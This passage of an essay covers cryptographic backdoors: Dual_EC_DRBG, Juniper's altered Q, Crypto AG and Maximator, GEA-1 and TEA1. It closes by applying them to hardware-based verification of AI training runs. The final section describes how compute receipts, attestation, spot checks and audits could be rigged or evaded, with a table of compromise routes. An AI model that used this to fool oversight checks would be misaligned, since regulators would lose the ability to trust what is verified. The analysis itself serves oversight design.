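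Others on the committee did understand. By January 2005, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom had worked out the attack, though they apparently did not tell the committee. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it in 2005, two years before his public talk with Dan Shumow. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. It added that other users could reasonably generate their own points.

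Kelsey recalls that the trapdoor "didn't seem like a real threat". He says the obvious remedy would have been to generate new points in a way anyone could verify and make those the default. The committee did not do this, partly because at least one vendor had already built the original points into a product. Bernstein and colleagues argue that NIST could have recommended a new Q and still allowed the NSA's as an option, which would have met the agency's stated need.

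### The Certicom patent

On 21 January 2005, seventeen months before NIST published the standard, Certicom filed a provisional patent application that described the trapdoor. In it, Brown and Vanstone wrote that whoever chose the points might hold information that would reveal all the generator's future output. They suggested that law enforcement agencies could use this for key escrow, and noted that web connections would expose the output an agency needed. They also explained how to prevent the attack by deriving Q from a hash, much as Johnson had suggested.

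The American patent office sends applications that might affect national security to defence agencies, which can ask it to keep them secret. It referred Certicom's application to the Department of Defense in the spring of 2005. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA, part of that department, knew of the trapdoor by April 2005 at the latest. The department recommended against a secrecy order in February 2006, and the NSA made the same recommendation on the full application in April 2007.

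The World Intellectual Property Organization had already put the application online in July 2006, a month after NIST published the standard. Hardly anyone noticed until December 2013, when somebody mentioned it on Twitter and Tanja Lange presented it at a hacker conference in Germany. Brown said afterwards that he had tried to make the possibility known "at first quietly", through the patent and a comment in a March 2006 paper. He had expected publicity to lead the committee and NIST to withdraw the default points.

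Patents were a poor way to warn users, because programmers choosing a random number generator had little reason to search for them. But the filing shows that a competent cryptographer could find the trapdoor from the draft standard, without access to the NSA.

### How NIST answered the objections

NIST published its draft on 16 December 2005 and allowed six and a half weeks for comments. Gjøsteen's paper on the bias arrived in March 2006, after the deadline, and NIST later left it out of its collection of public comments. Lateness does not explain why NIST failed to act on the paper, because NIST dealt with other late comments, including some that Johnson sent on 31 March, and kept editing the text into May.

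Felten attributes the decision not to fix the bias to the NSA, which told NIST that a fix was unnecessary. NIST accepted this even though the bias breached its own requirements for such generators, as Kelsey acknowledges in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015).

NIST responded to concerns about P and Q with an appendix that told users how to generate their own points, but the same standard gave them strong reasons not to. Project Bullrun quotes its advice to keep the points provided "to avoid using potentially weak points". The standard also required those points in any product that needed certification under FIPS 140-2, the American government's standard for cryptographic products. NIST's instructions to testing laboratories also covered only the default points.

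A company that wanted this certificate therefore had to use the NSA's points, even though the appendix allowed others. Companies that did not need the certificate could choose their own, but Kelsey knew of nobody who had. Felten notes that NIST required users who generated new points to show that they had done so verifiably at random, but never required the NSA to show this for the defaults.

The rule looks suspicious, but it may have been an oversight. It was already in the ANSI draft of June 2004, before the committee added the section on alternative points, and nobody changed it afterwards. A testing laboratory would also find it easier to check every product against the same constants. But the rule defeated the concession the NSA had offered when the committee brought up the trapdoor, and nobody involved seems to have pointed this out.

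The published standard also gave little information about who had designed what, and a reader in 2006 deciding whether to trust the points could not learn from it who had made them. It named two authors, Kelsey and his NIST colleague Elaine Barker, and NIST put its NSA co-authors in the acknowledgements. Bernstein and colleagues found no document from the time that publicly identified the NSA as the source of Dual_EC_DRBG.

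### Why the 2007 warning did not end it

Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack in a short, informal talk at a cryptography conference in Santa Barbara in August 2007. In November, the security writer Bruce Schneier brought it to a wider audience in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*. He advised against using the algorithm under any circumstances, and wrote that outsiders could not know whether the secret numbers were held by the NSA, one of its employees acting alone, or somebody at NIST or on the ANSI committee.

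NIST told Schneier that it was not withdrawing the algorithm because it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" those numbers. Only someone who held the trapdoor value could have supplied such evidence, and they had no reason to. A NIST staff member later told the reviewers that the institute had asked whether it thought there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

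Cryptographers did not press the point because, by the end of 2007, they regarded Dual_EC_DRBG as dead. The same standard included three faster generators, so there seemed to be no reason for anyone to choose this one. But NIST's public list of certified products showed that some used it. More than 50 cryptographic modules eventually included the generator, according to NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, though this does not mean that customers used it.

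NIST also had no good procedure for receiving reports of faults in a finished standard. It invited comments on drafts for a fixed period, and as late as 2015 Kelsey said it was unclear where people should send criticism at other times. The banking committee approved its own version in 2007, and NIST reissued its standard with the algorithm still in it.

### RSA Security's default

The algorithm's most important user was RSA Security, which had made it the default in its BSAFE library. *The strange story of “Extended Random”* notes that RSA had not exactly kept this secret, but cryptographers missed it because they did not imagine anyone would do it.

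In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA US$10 million for that default, and that RSA's business staff, not its technologists, had made the decision. Within days, RSA denied having entered into any contract with the intention of weakening its products or introducing backdoors. It said that it had chosen the algorithm in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and that it had continued to rely on NIST's judgement after the concerns of 2007. It declined to discuss the details of its dealings with customers, so the statement did not settle whether the NSA had paid it.

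RSA's denial and Reuters' report can both be true. A company could accept money to promote an algorithm without knowing it had a backdoor, and in 2004 nobody had publicly described one. The defence is weaker after 2007, because by then RSA's engineers could read how the attack worked, and the library offered faster alternatives that were not under suspicion.

If RSA adopted the algorithm in 2004, it did so before ISO or NIST had approved it. Kelsey did not name the vendor whose use of the original points had discouraged the committee from changing them. If that vendor was RSA, its early adoption helped keep those points in the standard that it later cited in its defence.

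RSA relied on NIST, and NIST relied on the NSA. RSA's customers relied on all three, probably without knowing that the NSA was involved. At the end of his 2013 slides, Kelsey listed "Transitive trust?" among the questions the affair had raised.

### The 2013 disclosures and the withdrawal

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica published articles based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The articles described a programme called SIGINT (signals intelligence) Enabling, which aimed, among other things, to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influence standards for public-key technologies. The New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness two Microsoft researchers had found in a 2006 NIST standard. It also reported that the NSA had pushed the standard on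 the international group and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse". The article did not name Dual_EC_DRBG, but the description fitted no other standard, and the newspaper named it a few days later.

NIST reopened the standard for comment on 10 September and, in a bulletin the same month, strongly recommended against using the algorithm. It published a draft without Dual_EC_DRBG in April 2014 and made the removal final in June 2015. In its press release, NIST referred to "concerns that it might contain a weakness" but did not announce that it had found a backdoor. Kelsey had also mentioned that the algorithm was slow and that vendors were already hurrying to remove it.

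### Documented, reported and inferred

The best documented evidence concerns the NSA's control over the points. NIST's staff have confirmed that the agency supplied them and said that it had made them by a classified method. Johnson wrote in an email, long before the scandal, that the NSA had stopped him from discussing a method that outsiders could check. These facts are more significant because the NSA had used such a method before. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology heard that the NSA had generated an earlier set of elliptic curves for NIST by hashing a seed, and that NIST had repeated the calculation and confirmed the result. Some cryptographers distrust those curves too, because the NSA could have tried many seeds, but others could at least repeat the calculation.

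Johnson's description of Q as a public key is close to an admission that somebody at the NSA once held the matching secret number, but any Q on the curve is "in essence" the public key for some private key, even if Q's maker does not know that key. Johnson then described the public procedure as something that could have been done instead, which suggests that the NSA did start from a secret number. But he was reporting what he had heard, and a designer who starts from a secret number can still destroy it afterwards.

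The evidence reported from classified papers is closer to direct proof of intent. The budget document behind the SIGINT Enabling reports shows a policy of weakening commercial encryption. Felten quotes its claim that, to consumers and other adversaries, the altered systems' security "remains intact", which is a fair description of what a trapdoor value is supposed to achieve. But the budget passages quoted by Kostyuk and Landau and by Felten are general and do not mention Dual_EC_DRBG. The link to this algorithm comes from the memos that the New York Times summarised, and outsiders cannot check how explicit those memos were without the full text. The phrase "a challenge in finesse" could describe planting a backdoor or simply a difficult negotiation at ISO.

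Reuters' account of the payment to RSA is also journalism, but it does not depend on the Snowden documents in the same way. The payment bears on motive because an agency that wanted the algorithm only for its own equipment had no obvious need to pay a company to make it the default for everyone else.

Several important steps in the case for intent are still inferences. No public document shows the NSA generating the trapdoor value, storing it or using it to decrypt a connection. It is also not established that the agency opposed a fix for the bias because the fix would have closed the backdoor. The change of March 2007 and the proposal for Extended Random would both have helped an attacker, but each had a stated purpose. The case against them is that they served those purposes poorly or that the purposes were unconvincing. These choices are more suspicious together than separately, because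 an honest designer might have made any one of them but would have been unlikely to make all of them in a way that helped the holder of the trapdoor value.

### The NSA's explanation

The fullest defence has come from Richard George, the former NSA technical director who doubted that the attack was practical. In the same May 2014 talk, he said that the agency had wanted the algorithm for its own use and had told the standards bodies that "nobody else is gonna use it, because it looks ugly, it's really slow". He said others could put in whatever parameters they liked, as long as the NSA's remained available. He has also dismissed claims about NSA weaknesses in algorithms as "just innuendo", according to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*. In that remark he criticised the evidence but did not directly deny that the agency kept the trapdoor value.

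Part of George's account has support. NIST told its reviewers that it had left the algorithm largely unchanged because the Department of Defense was already using it as specified. That use would explain why the NSA did not want new points, and perhaps why it thought the bias, which had little practical effect, was not worth fixing. But it does not rule out a backdoor. The NSA could have planted one and still felt safe using the algorithm in its own devices because it believed nobody else could exploit it.

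Other facts fit his account badly. The certification rule stopped many users from choosing their own parameters. If Reuters is right, the NSA also paid to spread an algorithm that, by his account, it expected nobody else to want. As of 2015, Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the agency on either point or on its instruction to Johnson.

A better reason for caution is the NSA's record with the Data Encryption Standard. The agency changed the cipher's tables without explaining the changes, and critics suspected a backdoor, but cryptographers later found that the changes had made the cipher stronger. A refusal to explain a design is therefore not proof of sabotage. The NSA also could have asked for secrecy over the Certicom patent and did not, which could count in its favour, but this is weak evidence either way. A secrecy order against a Canadian company might have drawn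 attention to the trapdoor, and the application had been online for nine months when the NSA gave its own recommendation in 2007.

### Why "suspected" is still the right word

People who have studied the affair closely differ in how certainly they say that the NSA built in a backdoor. Kostyuk and Landau state it as fact. Felten considered it "highly likely", and Kelsey told an audience of cryptographers that the NSA "is alleged" to have chosen the points this way. Kelsey had worked on the standard and had an institutional reason to be careful, but his wording also matches what NIST had been able to establish.

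The mathematical weakness and the NSA's role in choosing the points are not in doubt. The open question is whether the agency kept the trapdoor value and promoted the algorithm in order to use it. The evidence makes this much more likely than not, and the innocent explanations account for some of the facts but not all of them together. However, there is no known equivalent of the internal histories that exist for Crypto AG. The NSA has not acknowledged a backdoor, and nobody has published the trapdoor value or a document showing that the NSA held it.

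## What happens when outsiders find or take over a hidden weakness

In 2012 an intruder replaced the Q in the version of Dual_EC_DRBG that Juniper's customers used, presumably with one whose trapdoor value the intruder knew. This case and several others test the NOBUS belief.

### How ScreenOS exposed its random numbers

Juniper's NetScreen devices run virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links over the public internet. In October 2008 Juniper released version 6.2 of the devices' operating system, ScreenOS, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with the standard P but Juniper's own Q. The company has never explained how it generated this Q, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone knew the matching trapdoor value.

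ScreenOS was supposed to have a second safeguard. Dual_EC_DRBG would only seed an older generator, X9.31, and the rest of the software would use X9.31's output. This should have stopped the attack by keeping the raw output of Dual_EC_DRBG hidden.

A programming error disabled the X9.31 step. The main routine was meant to fill a 32-byte block of memory with X9.31 output, eight bytes at a time, until a counter reached 32. But it first called a reseeding routine that used the same counter and left it at 32, so the main routine treated the block as full and never ran X9.31. The reseeding routine had also stored 32 bytes of Dual_EC_DRBG output in that block, and ScreenOS returned these as its random numbers. According to Checkoway and colleagues, several experienced researchers who knew that the code probably contained a bug still missed the error, until Willem Pinckaers noticed the shared counter.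 The laboratory that certified ScreenOS for the US government also missed it.

When ScreenOS sets up a VPN connection, it sends a nonce, which the same release lengthened from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs to see at least 26 bytes of a single output, so the old nonces would have revealed too little. The new ones revealed a complete output and part of the next, as in Shumow and Ferguson's test. Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic advantage in a nonce longer than 20 bytes.

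ScreenOS 6.2 also began generating nonces in advance. This mattered because an eavesdropper could calculate a connection's secret key from its nonce only if the device had generated the nonce first. In a simple configuration, the device used its first four random numbers as nonces and the next two as secret keys. The first connection then used number 1 as its nonce and number 5 as its key, so an eavesdropper could calculate the key from the nonce. If the device had not generated nonces in advance, the eavesdropper would have had to record an earlier connection as well.

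As far as anyone outside the company knows, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. Checkoway and colleagues consider the changes more important than the later intrusion, because they made it possible to decrypt connections by replacing only Q.

### The replacement of Q

Some time before August 2012, someone with access to Juniper's source code changed the x-coordinate of Q, along with the expected result of a built-in self-test that would otherwise have failed. Juniper distributed the altered code in its official releases for more than three years. Whoever chose the new Q could presumably decrypt connections to devices running these releases, while anyone who knew the trapdoor value for Juniper's original Q no longer could. By April 2013 someone had also inserted a fixed password that gave full control of a device, apparently as a separate operation.

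In October 2013, after NIST had warned against Dual_EC_DRBG, Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS should not be vulnerable because it used Juniper's own Q and passed the output through the X9.31 generator. Both reasons were wrong, since releases at the time contained the intruder's Q and X9.31 never ran. Juniper found the unauthorised code during an internal review and announced it on 17 December 2015. Its first fix restored its original Q but kept Dual_EC_DRBG. Juniper agreed to remove the algorithm only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

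### What the firmware could prove

Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues first published their reconstruction in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016). They had no access to Juniper's source code or staff, so they took apart and compared dozens of ScreenOS releases from nearly a decade. They then bought a NetScreen device and installed a Q whose trapdoor value they knew. They recorded one connection in each of three VPN configurations and decrypted each using only its own traffic.

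In the older version of the protocol that sets up VPN connections, a strong shared password still protected the traffic, although many customers chose weak ones. In the newer version, the password gave no protection against this attack.

The firmware shows that ScreenOS had been open to this attack since 2008 and that somebody replaced Q in 2012. It doesn't show who did it or whether they decrypted any traffic. In 2020 Reuters, citing two people familiar with the case, reported that investigators had blamed the Chinese government. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the intruders belonged to APT5, a hacking group linked to China, and that Juniper had adopted Dual_EC_DRBG because the US Department of Defense insisted on it. Both accounts may be right, but they rely mainly on unnamed sources, and the public can't examine their evidence as it can the firmware.

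Congress learned little about the Juniper incident. Checkoway and colleagues wanted to know why Juniper had chosen Dual_EC_DRBG, whom it had consulted and how it had made its Q. They write that the company failed or refused to give further details despite a congressional hearing. Members of Congress wrote to Juniper with similar questions in 2020. According to Reuters, Juniper told them that an unnamed national government had converted a mechanism first created by the NSA. Senator Ron Wyden's office said that in 2018 the NSA had mentioned a "lessons learned" report on the incident, but that the agency later could not find it.

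The intruder did not need to discover the NSA's trapdoor value, and there is no sign that anyone has. In that narrow sense, the NOBUS belief held. But ScreenOS already had everything the intruder needed for a backdoor except a suitable Q, and no test of its output could have revealed the change to Q. Adding a backdoor to an ordinary product usually requires extensive changes, which reviewers may notice.

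### Maximator

More people could exploit the weakness at Crypto AG because one of the owners shared it. Jacobs (2020), in *Maximator*, revealed a signals intelligence alliance of the same name, which Denmark started with Sweden and Germany in 1976. The Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985.

Jacobs relies on three independent sources in the Dutch intelligence community and on documents, including booklets from the alliance's meetings. According to *A unique note from the BND about European SIGINT alliances* (2020), the Frankfurter Rundschau published a second piece of evidence that July, a handwritten note by a BND employee describing European intelligence alliances.

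The BND gave its partners the algorithms of Crypto AG's weakened machines but did not normally tell them how to break the ciphers, so each country had to find its own method. A common one was the correlation attack, which tests each shift register separately against the keystream. Academic cryptographers published this technique in the late 1980s, which annoyed the agencies already using it.

An internal BND document lists Denmark, France, Britain, Israel, the Netherlands and Sweden among the countries that learned technical details but were not supposed to learn who owned Crypto AG. The Dutch service TIVC, a fairly small organisation, claims to have read messages from almost 75 countries, many of which presumably used other makers' equipment or their own ciphers.

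This was still a success for the CIA and the BND, because the additional readers were friendly, but it meant that far more governments than the two that owned the company could read its customers' messages. Belgium, a NATO member, had not been invited to join Maximator because it lacked the necessary expertise. It bought weakened Crypto AG machines, so the members of Maximator and the American-led Five Eyes alliance could read its messages.

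The Dutch also relied on specialised hardware to stay ahead of others. To read a message from the civilian Aroflex, the Philips machine that Siemens sold outside NATO, TIVC had to solve up to 16.8 million systems of equations, each with 150 equations and about 110 unknowns. General-purpose computers of the time could not do this, so Philips designed a chip that did it in at most 42 minutes. The Dutch sold the finished device to the United States and to their Maximator partners. A modern desktop computer could probably do the same work in minutes.

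### The Falklands War

When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, its navy and diplomats were using Crypto AG's HC-550 and HC-570, two machines with the same cipher. The Dutch had received the algorithm from the BND and were already reading the messages. Britain's codebreaking agency, GCHQ, had neglected Argentina and could not read them. A Dutch source directly involved told Jacobs that GCHQ asked for help and that a TIVC specialist went to Britain to explain how the machines worked. GCHQ then had to find its own way to break the cipher.

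A BND author writes instead that Britain "of course" got its solutions from the Americans. Jacobs suggests that GCHQ may have asked both and that the Dutch answered first, since Washington hesitated for some weeks before taking sides. This is plausible, but the Dutch account comes from one source, and Britain has not published its own.

Argentina found out during the war that its messages were not secure. The usual explanation is that the British MP Ted Rowlands revealed on 3 April that GCHQ was reading Argentine diplomatic messages. In another version, which circulates among Dutch intelligence officers, the Argentines shot down a British pilot carrying information that could only have come from their own communications.

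Argentina could not replace its machines quickly, so it began changing their keys every hour instead of every three days. Codebreakers then had much less text encrypted under any one key, and Jacobs writes that this made the messages much harder to read. Within weeks, and without access to the cipher's designers, Argentina had reduced the value of a weakness that the agencies had kept usable for years.

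### GEA-1

Independent researchers later found weak ciphers in products that ordinary people and companies used. One was GEA-1, which encrypted mobile data between a phone and the nearest base station. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) had its expert group on security algorithms, SAGE, design it in 1998. The cipher had to have a 64-bit key and be "generally exportable" under the restrictions of the time. The specification stayed secret, but an anonymous source gave it to Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, who analyzed the cipher in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021).

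GEA-1 has three shift registers with 31, 32 and 33 cells. At the start of a message, it fills them by mixing the key with some public values. Beierle and colleagues found that the first and third registers together can start in only 2^40 combinations, or about a trillion, although their 64 cells should allow about 2^64. Each register on its own behaves as expected.

An attacker first calculates a table of the second register's possible outputs. The table takes up about 45 gigabytes and can be reused in every later attack. The attacker then tries the trillion combinations for the other two registers. For each one, they subtract the two registers' output from a known piece of keystream and look up the remainder in the table. A match reveals the starting positions of all three registers, and the attacker can work backwards from these to the key. Only 65 known bits of keystream are needed. Once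 the table was built, the attack took an average of 25 minutes on a cluster of four 64-core processors.

To test whether the flaw could be an accident, the researchers generated a million random pairs of registers with the same lengths as the first and third. GEA-1 loses 24 of the 64 bits, while none of the random pairs lost more than nine, and only five lost nine. The number of pairs fell by a factor of about four for each additional bit lost. If this pattern continued, a loss of 24 bits would occur by chance about once in 200 trillion designs. This figure extrapolates far beyond the range of the experiment, so it only gives a sense of scale. Amzaleg and Dinur's *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2* also describes the weakness as presumably intentional.

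Export rules are the likely reason for GEA-1's weakness. In 1998, for example, France exempted ciphers from authorisation for use and import if an attacker could find the key in at most 2^40 trials. The exemption did not cover supply or export, so the match with GEA-1 is suggestive but does not prove that the designers had this rule in mind. ETSI's public report on the design process mentioned the export requirement, but not that a 64-bit key would give 40-bit security.

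Two other researchers, Nohl and Melette, had worked out much of GEA-1's structure by 2011. They broke it on stage in under 15 minutes but did not publish the details of their attack. ETSI banned the cipher from new phones in 2013. Its successor, GEA-2, showed no sign of a deliberate flaw. Beierle and colleagues could still break it in about 2^45 steps, but only if they knew 1,600 consecutive bytes of keystream, which are much harder to obtain in practice.

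### TEA1 and the 2025 findings

SAGE also produced TEA1, one of the four original ciphers for TETRA, a radio standard that police forces, ports, railways and power companies use. TEA2 is reserved for European emergency services and TEA3 for those elsewhere. Anyone may use TEA1 or TEA4, though TEA4 is little used. Manufacturers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see any of the four.

Researchers at Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio without signing anything. They used a software flaw to run their own programs on it. The radio kept the ciphers encrypted in a protected part of its memory, so the researchers worked out the decryption key by measuring tiny differences in how long the radio took to decrypt data.

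*All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) reports that TEA1 shortens its key to 32 bits before doing anything else, and that trying every shortened key took 52 seconds on a graphics card from 2016. An attacker can recognise the right key by testing it on messages that the network sends several times, since only the right key decrypts all the copies to the same text. With shortened keys from three radio channels, the researchers could recover the full 80-bit key in another seven minutes. The full key works across the whole network.

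Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) reports that Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, said that 32 bits were thought relatively secure in 1995 and that an attacker could only eavesdrop. The claim about 32 bits is hard to accept, given how quickly even a laptop from 1998 could find the key. He is wrong that an attacker could only eavesdrop, because TETRA does not authenticate individual transmissions, so someone who has the key can also forge them. Forgery matters because TEA1 encrypts data for pipelines, railway signals and the electricity grid, as the journalist Kim Zetter pointed out to Murgatroyd in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He replied that export controls had shaped all these ciphers, and also said that his own committee had not known about the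 shorter key until SAGE delivered the algorithm.

Other people had probably found the weakness earlier. After extracting TEA1, Meijer and colleagues learned that a group at Ruhr University Bochum had obtained it from an anonymous source and noticed the same flaw, but did not intend to publish. Manufacturers in many countries also held the specification, so Midnight Blue's *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023) argues that the most capable adversaries had probably stolen the specification or obtained it from a local manufacturer. No public evidence shows that they did, but a state reading foreign police radio would have had no reason to announce it.

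TEA1 cannot be repaired in a way that still works with existing radios. To switch to another cipher, an operator must update or replace every device, which many cannot afford. Meijer and colleagues suggested adding end-to-end encryption, a second layer that protects a message from one radio to another. They thought this would probably be adequate but could not vouch for the available products, because those were also secret.

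In August 2025 the same team reported that one of those products, an end-to-end cipher they had extracted from a radio, reduced its 128-bit key to 56 bits. That makes it much stronger than TEA1, but still weak. In 1998 a digital-rights group built a machine for about US$250,000 that could search all the 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard. Customers who paid for the second layer because they did not trust the first could have bought another weakened cipher.

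*Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* reports that TEA4 has a similar reduction, and that ETSI introduced three replacement ciphers with 192-bit keys in 2022 and made them public in 2024.

| Cipher | Main use | Nominal key length | Effective key length | Search shortened by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 | Mobile data | 64 bits | 40 bits | 17 million |
| TEA1 | Police and industrial radio | 80 bits | 32 bits | 280 trillion |
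| TEA4 | Industrial radio, rarely used | 80 bits | 56 bits | 17 million |
| End-to-end cipher reported in 2025 | Additional protection for TETRA | 128 bits | 56 bits | 5 billion trillion |

### A secret number and a weak design

No outsider has published the trapdoor value for Dual_EC_DRBG, although its specification has been public since 2006. The GEA-1 and TEA1 ciphers were secret, but researchers could break them soon after getting the algorithms. Secrecy delayed the researchers, but the ciphers were inside millions of devices, and somebody could take any one of them apart.

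But a trapdoor value protects the agency's exclusive access only as long as the product keeps the matching constants. An intruder who can change them can take over the access and shut the agency out. With a weak design, several parties can exploit the same flaw without shutting one another out. The NSA, the BND, the Dutch and the Argentine navy could all know about flaws in the same family of machines, and each had reasons to keep quiet. By the time someone publishes a weakness, the agency has therefore lost its exclusive access, and it may have lost it earlier.

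The two also differ in how easily a manufacturer can recover. Juniper could remove the intruder's Q by changing a few constants, although this couldn't protect traffic that someone had already recorded. Users of TEA1 needed a different cipher. An altered constant also leaves evidence in the software. A customer who compared two releases of ScreenOS in 2012 could have seen that Q had changed, but would still have needed to know that the constant mattered.

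### The defenders' case

Defenders of these operations can accept most of this and still argue that the intelligence outweighed the harm. According to Crypto Museum, Friedman warned American officials around 1950 that without a deal with Hagelin "we will be blind within a few years". The CIA's internal history later called the purchase of Crypto AG the intelligence coup of the century. It also describes the ability to read Argentine messages as critical to Britain's victory in the Falklands, and the BND's history suggests the operation may even have decided the war.

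The argument is fairly strong for Crypto AG. The owners read a large share of the world's diplomatic traffic for decades, and the other agencies known to have benefited were mostly friendly. The owners could also keep secure machines for themselves and selected allies, so most of the harm fell on foreign governments. A different defence applies to export-grade ciphers, since regulators might not have allowed the product to be sold abroad without the weakness. A 40-bit cipher stopped casual eavesdroppers in 1998, and some mobile operators were still using no encryption in 2011.

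Jacobs finds that the agencies' histories sometimes give Crypto AG too much credit for intelligence successes, and that the people who wrote them were not closely involved in the codebreaking. The histories connect its machines with messages about the 1991 murder of the former Iranian prime minister Shapour Bakhtiar, but a Dutch source says that Iran had encrypted those messages by hand. The Dutch also never saw Crypto AG traffic from Libya, which casts doubt on the machines' supposed role in solving the 1986 bombing of a Berlin discotheque.

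The defence is weakest for products that the agency's own side depends on. Juniper sold NetScreen devices to the US federal government, so the 2012 change put US government traffic at risk along with everyone else's. Weighing that risk against the benefits would require knowing what the intruder read and what, if anything, the NSA gained from Dual_EC_DRBG, and neither is public.

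## Where AI oversight would rely on the same kinds of trust

AI developers have good reason not to hand their models to inspectors, because anyone who copies a model can use it. Researchers have therefore proposed privacy-preserving oversight, in which a regulator checks that a developer follows a rule without seeing its models, data or code in full. The regulator then depends on whoever supplies the means of checking. If someone had secretly compromised that supplier, the regulator might fail to notice, as Egypt did with its Crypto AG machines.

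### Checking a training run

Suppose a developer needs a licence to train any model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This figure is only an example, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act and a former US executive order both attached duties to thresholds of this kind. The developer owns 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. Together, the chips could perform about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. The developer says its largest training run used 8 × 10^25 operations, and the regulator wants to confirm this without seeing the model.

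Examining that one run would not be enough, because the developer could have used the rest of the chips' time to continue it under another name. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes compute accounting. The developer proves what all its chips did, then shows that none of the other work contributed to a run above the limit and that the total adds up to the full capacity of its data centres.

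The evidence starts with a counter on the chip that records how many operations the chip performs. A program writes this number into a receipt, which could also contain a hash, or short fingerprint, of the model at the beginning and end of the period. If one receipt ends with the fingerprint that another begins with, the regulator adds their operation counts. A developer who stopped at 8 × 10^25 operations and later used another 5 × 10^25 on the same model would show a total of 1.3 × 10^26, which is over the limit.

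The chip signs each receipt with a secret key that is meant to stay inside the chip. The manufacturer has issued a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that the signature comes from a genuine chip. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running, and a verification service compares the attestation with a list of approved versions. Without this check, the developer could install a program that halves every number.

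The developer might still describe part of a training run as something else, such as answering customers' questions. One way to catch this is to repeat some of the work. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system in which a protected part of a computer recalculates a small random sample of training steps, compares the results with what the main chips reported, and issues a certificate if they agree. The system is meant to protect the privacy of people in the training data, but a compute check could use the same method. If the protected computer rechecks 1 per cent of the steps, a developer who falsifies 10 of them has about a 90 per cent chance of going undetected. For 500 false steps, the chance is below 1 per cent.

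The receipts from 20,000 chips would reveal a lot about the developer's business. The developer could keep them private and give the regulator a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof would show that the receipts have valid signatures, account for the declared chips' full capacity, and contain no chain of training above 10^26 operations.

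Finally, an auditor visits the data centre, counts the chips, compares their serial numbers with the receipts and signs a report. The receipts cannot reveal undeclared chips. By running 5,000 of these for the same 100 days, the developer could add about 4 × 10^25 operations to its main run and exceed the limit.

Chips can already attest to their identity and software, but the complete check is still a proposal. A zero-knowledge proof of the training would reduce the need to trust the chip. However, even the most efficient general-purpose proof systems cannot handle a full training run without major optimisation, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). Proving that a set of receipts adds up correctly is a much smaller task.

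### Whom the regulator has to trust

The regulator in this example relies on five parties. An adversary could try any of the five routes from the historical cases against each of them.

| Trusted party | Secret ownership | Rigged design | Rigged constants | Weak defaults | Later tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | An agency owns a company that supplies part of the chip | The counter misses some operations | The chip obeys commands signed with an undisclosed key | Counting is off unless the customer turns it on | A firmware update changes the counter |
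| Holder of the attestation keys | An agency owns the company that issues certificates | An agency can recalculate the chips' keys | A random number generator with a trapdoor makes the keys predictable | The verification service accepts outdated software | An intruder adds a false entry to the list of approved software |
| Software supplier | Shell companies hide who funds it | The program leaves some work out of the receipts | Someone with a trapdoor value can predict which steps the program will recheck | The program rechecks very few steps | An intruder alters an official release, as at Juniper |
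| Proof-system designer | An agency secretly funds the design team | The rules let some false statements pass | Someone keeps a secret left over from generating the parameters | Users get the weakest security level unless they choose another | Someone replaces the public parameters |
| Auditor | The developer or a government secretly owns the firm | The procedure leaves out some buildings | The developer knows in advance which chips the auditor will examine | The auditor relies on the developer's own inventory | Someone edits the inventory after the visit |

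A failure by any one of these parties can spoil the result, because each passes on the work of the others. If each of the five had an independent 2 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was would be almost 10 per cent. Adding another party therefore makes the system safer only if that party checks the others.

One company may fill several of these roles. For example, Nvidia offers a service called Fleet Intelligence for monitoring large numbers of chips (Nvidia, 2026). A program on the customer's computers collects data, uses Nvidia's attestation software and sends the results to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that others can audit it. An audit would help an outsider who suspected the program, but not one who suspected the chip or the keys.

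Secret ownership of Nvidia is hard to imagine because Nvidia is a large, publicly traded company. A small auditing firm or software supplier with a few important clients would be a more likely target, and would more closely resemble Crypto AG. A government might not need to own a chip maker if it could influence the company in other ways.

### Trusted setups and P = dQ

Of these possible weaknesses, the parameters of a proof system most closely resemble Dual_EC_DRBG. Some proof systems need public parameters that somebody generates from a secret number, in a process called a trusted setup. Anyone who keeps that number can later prove false statements.

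In a simplified version of one common method, the person running the setup chooses a secret number t, say 5. They take a point G on an elliptic curve, publish G, tG and t²G (here G, 5G and 25G), and are then supposed to destroy t. Outsiders who see only the points would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find t.

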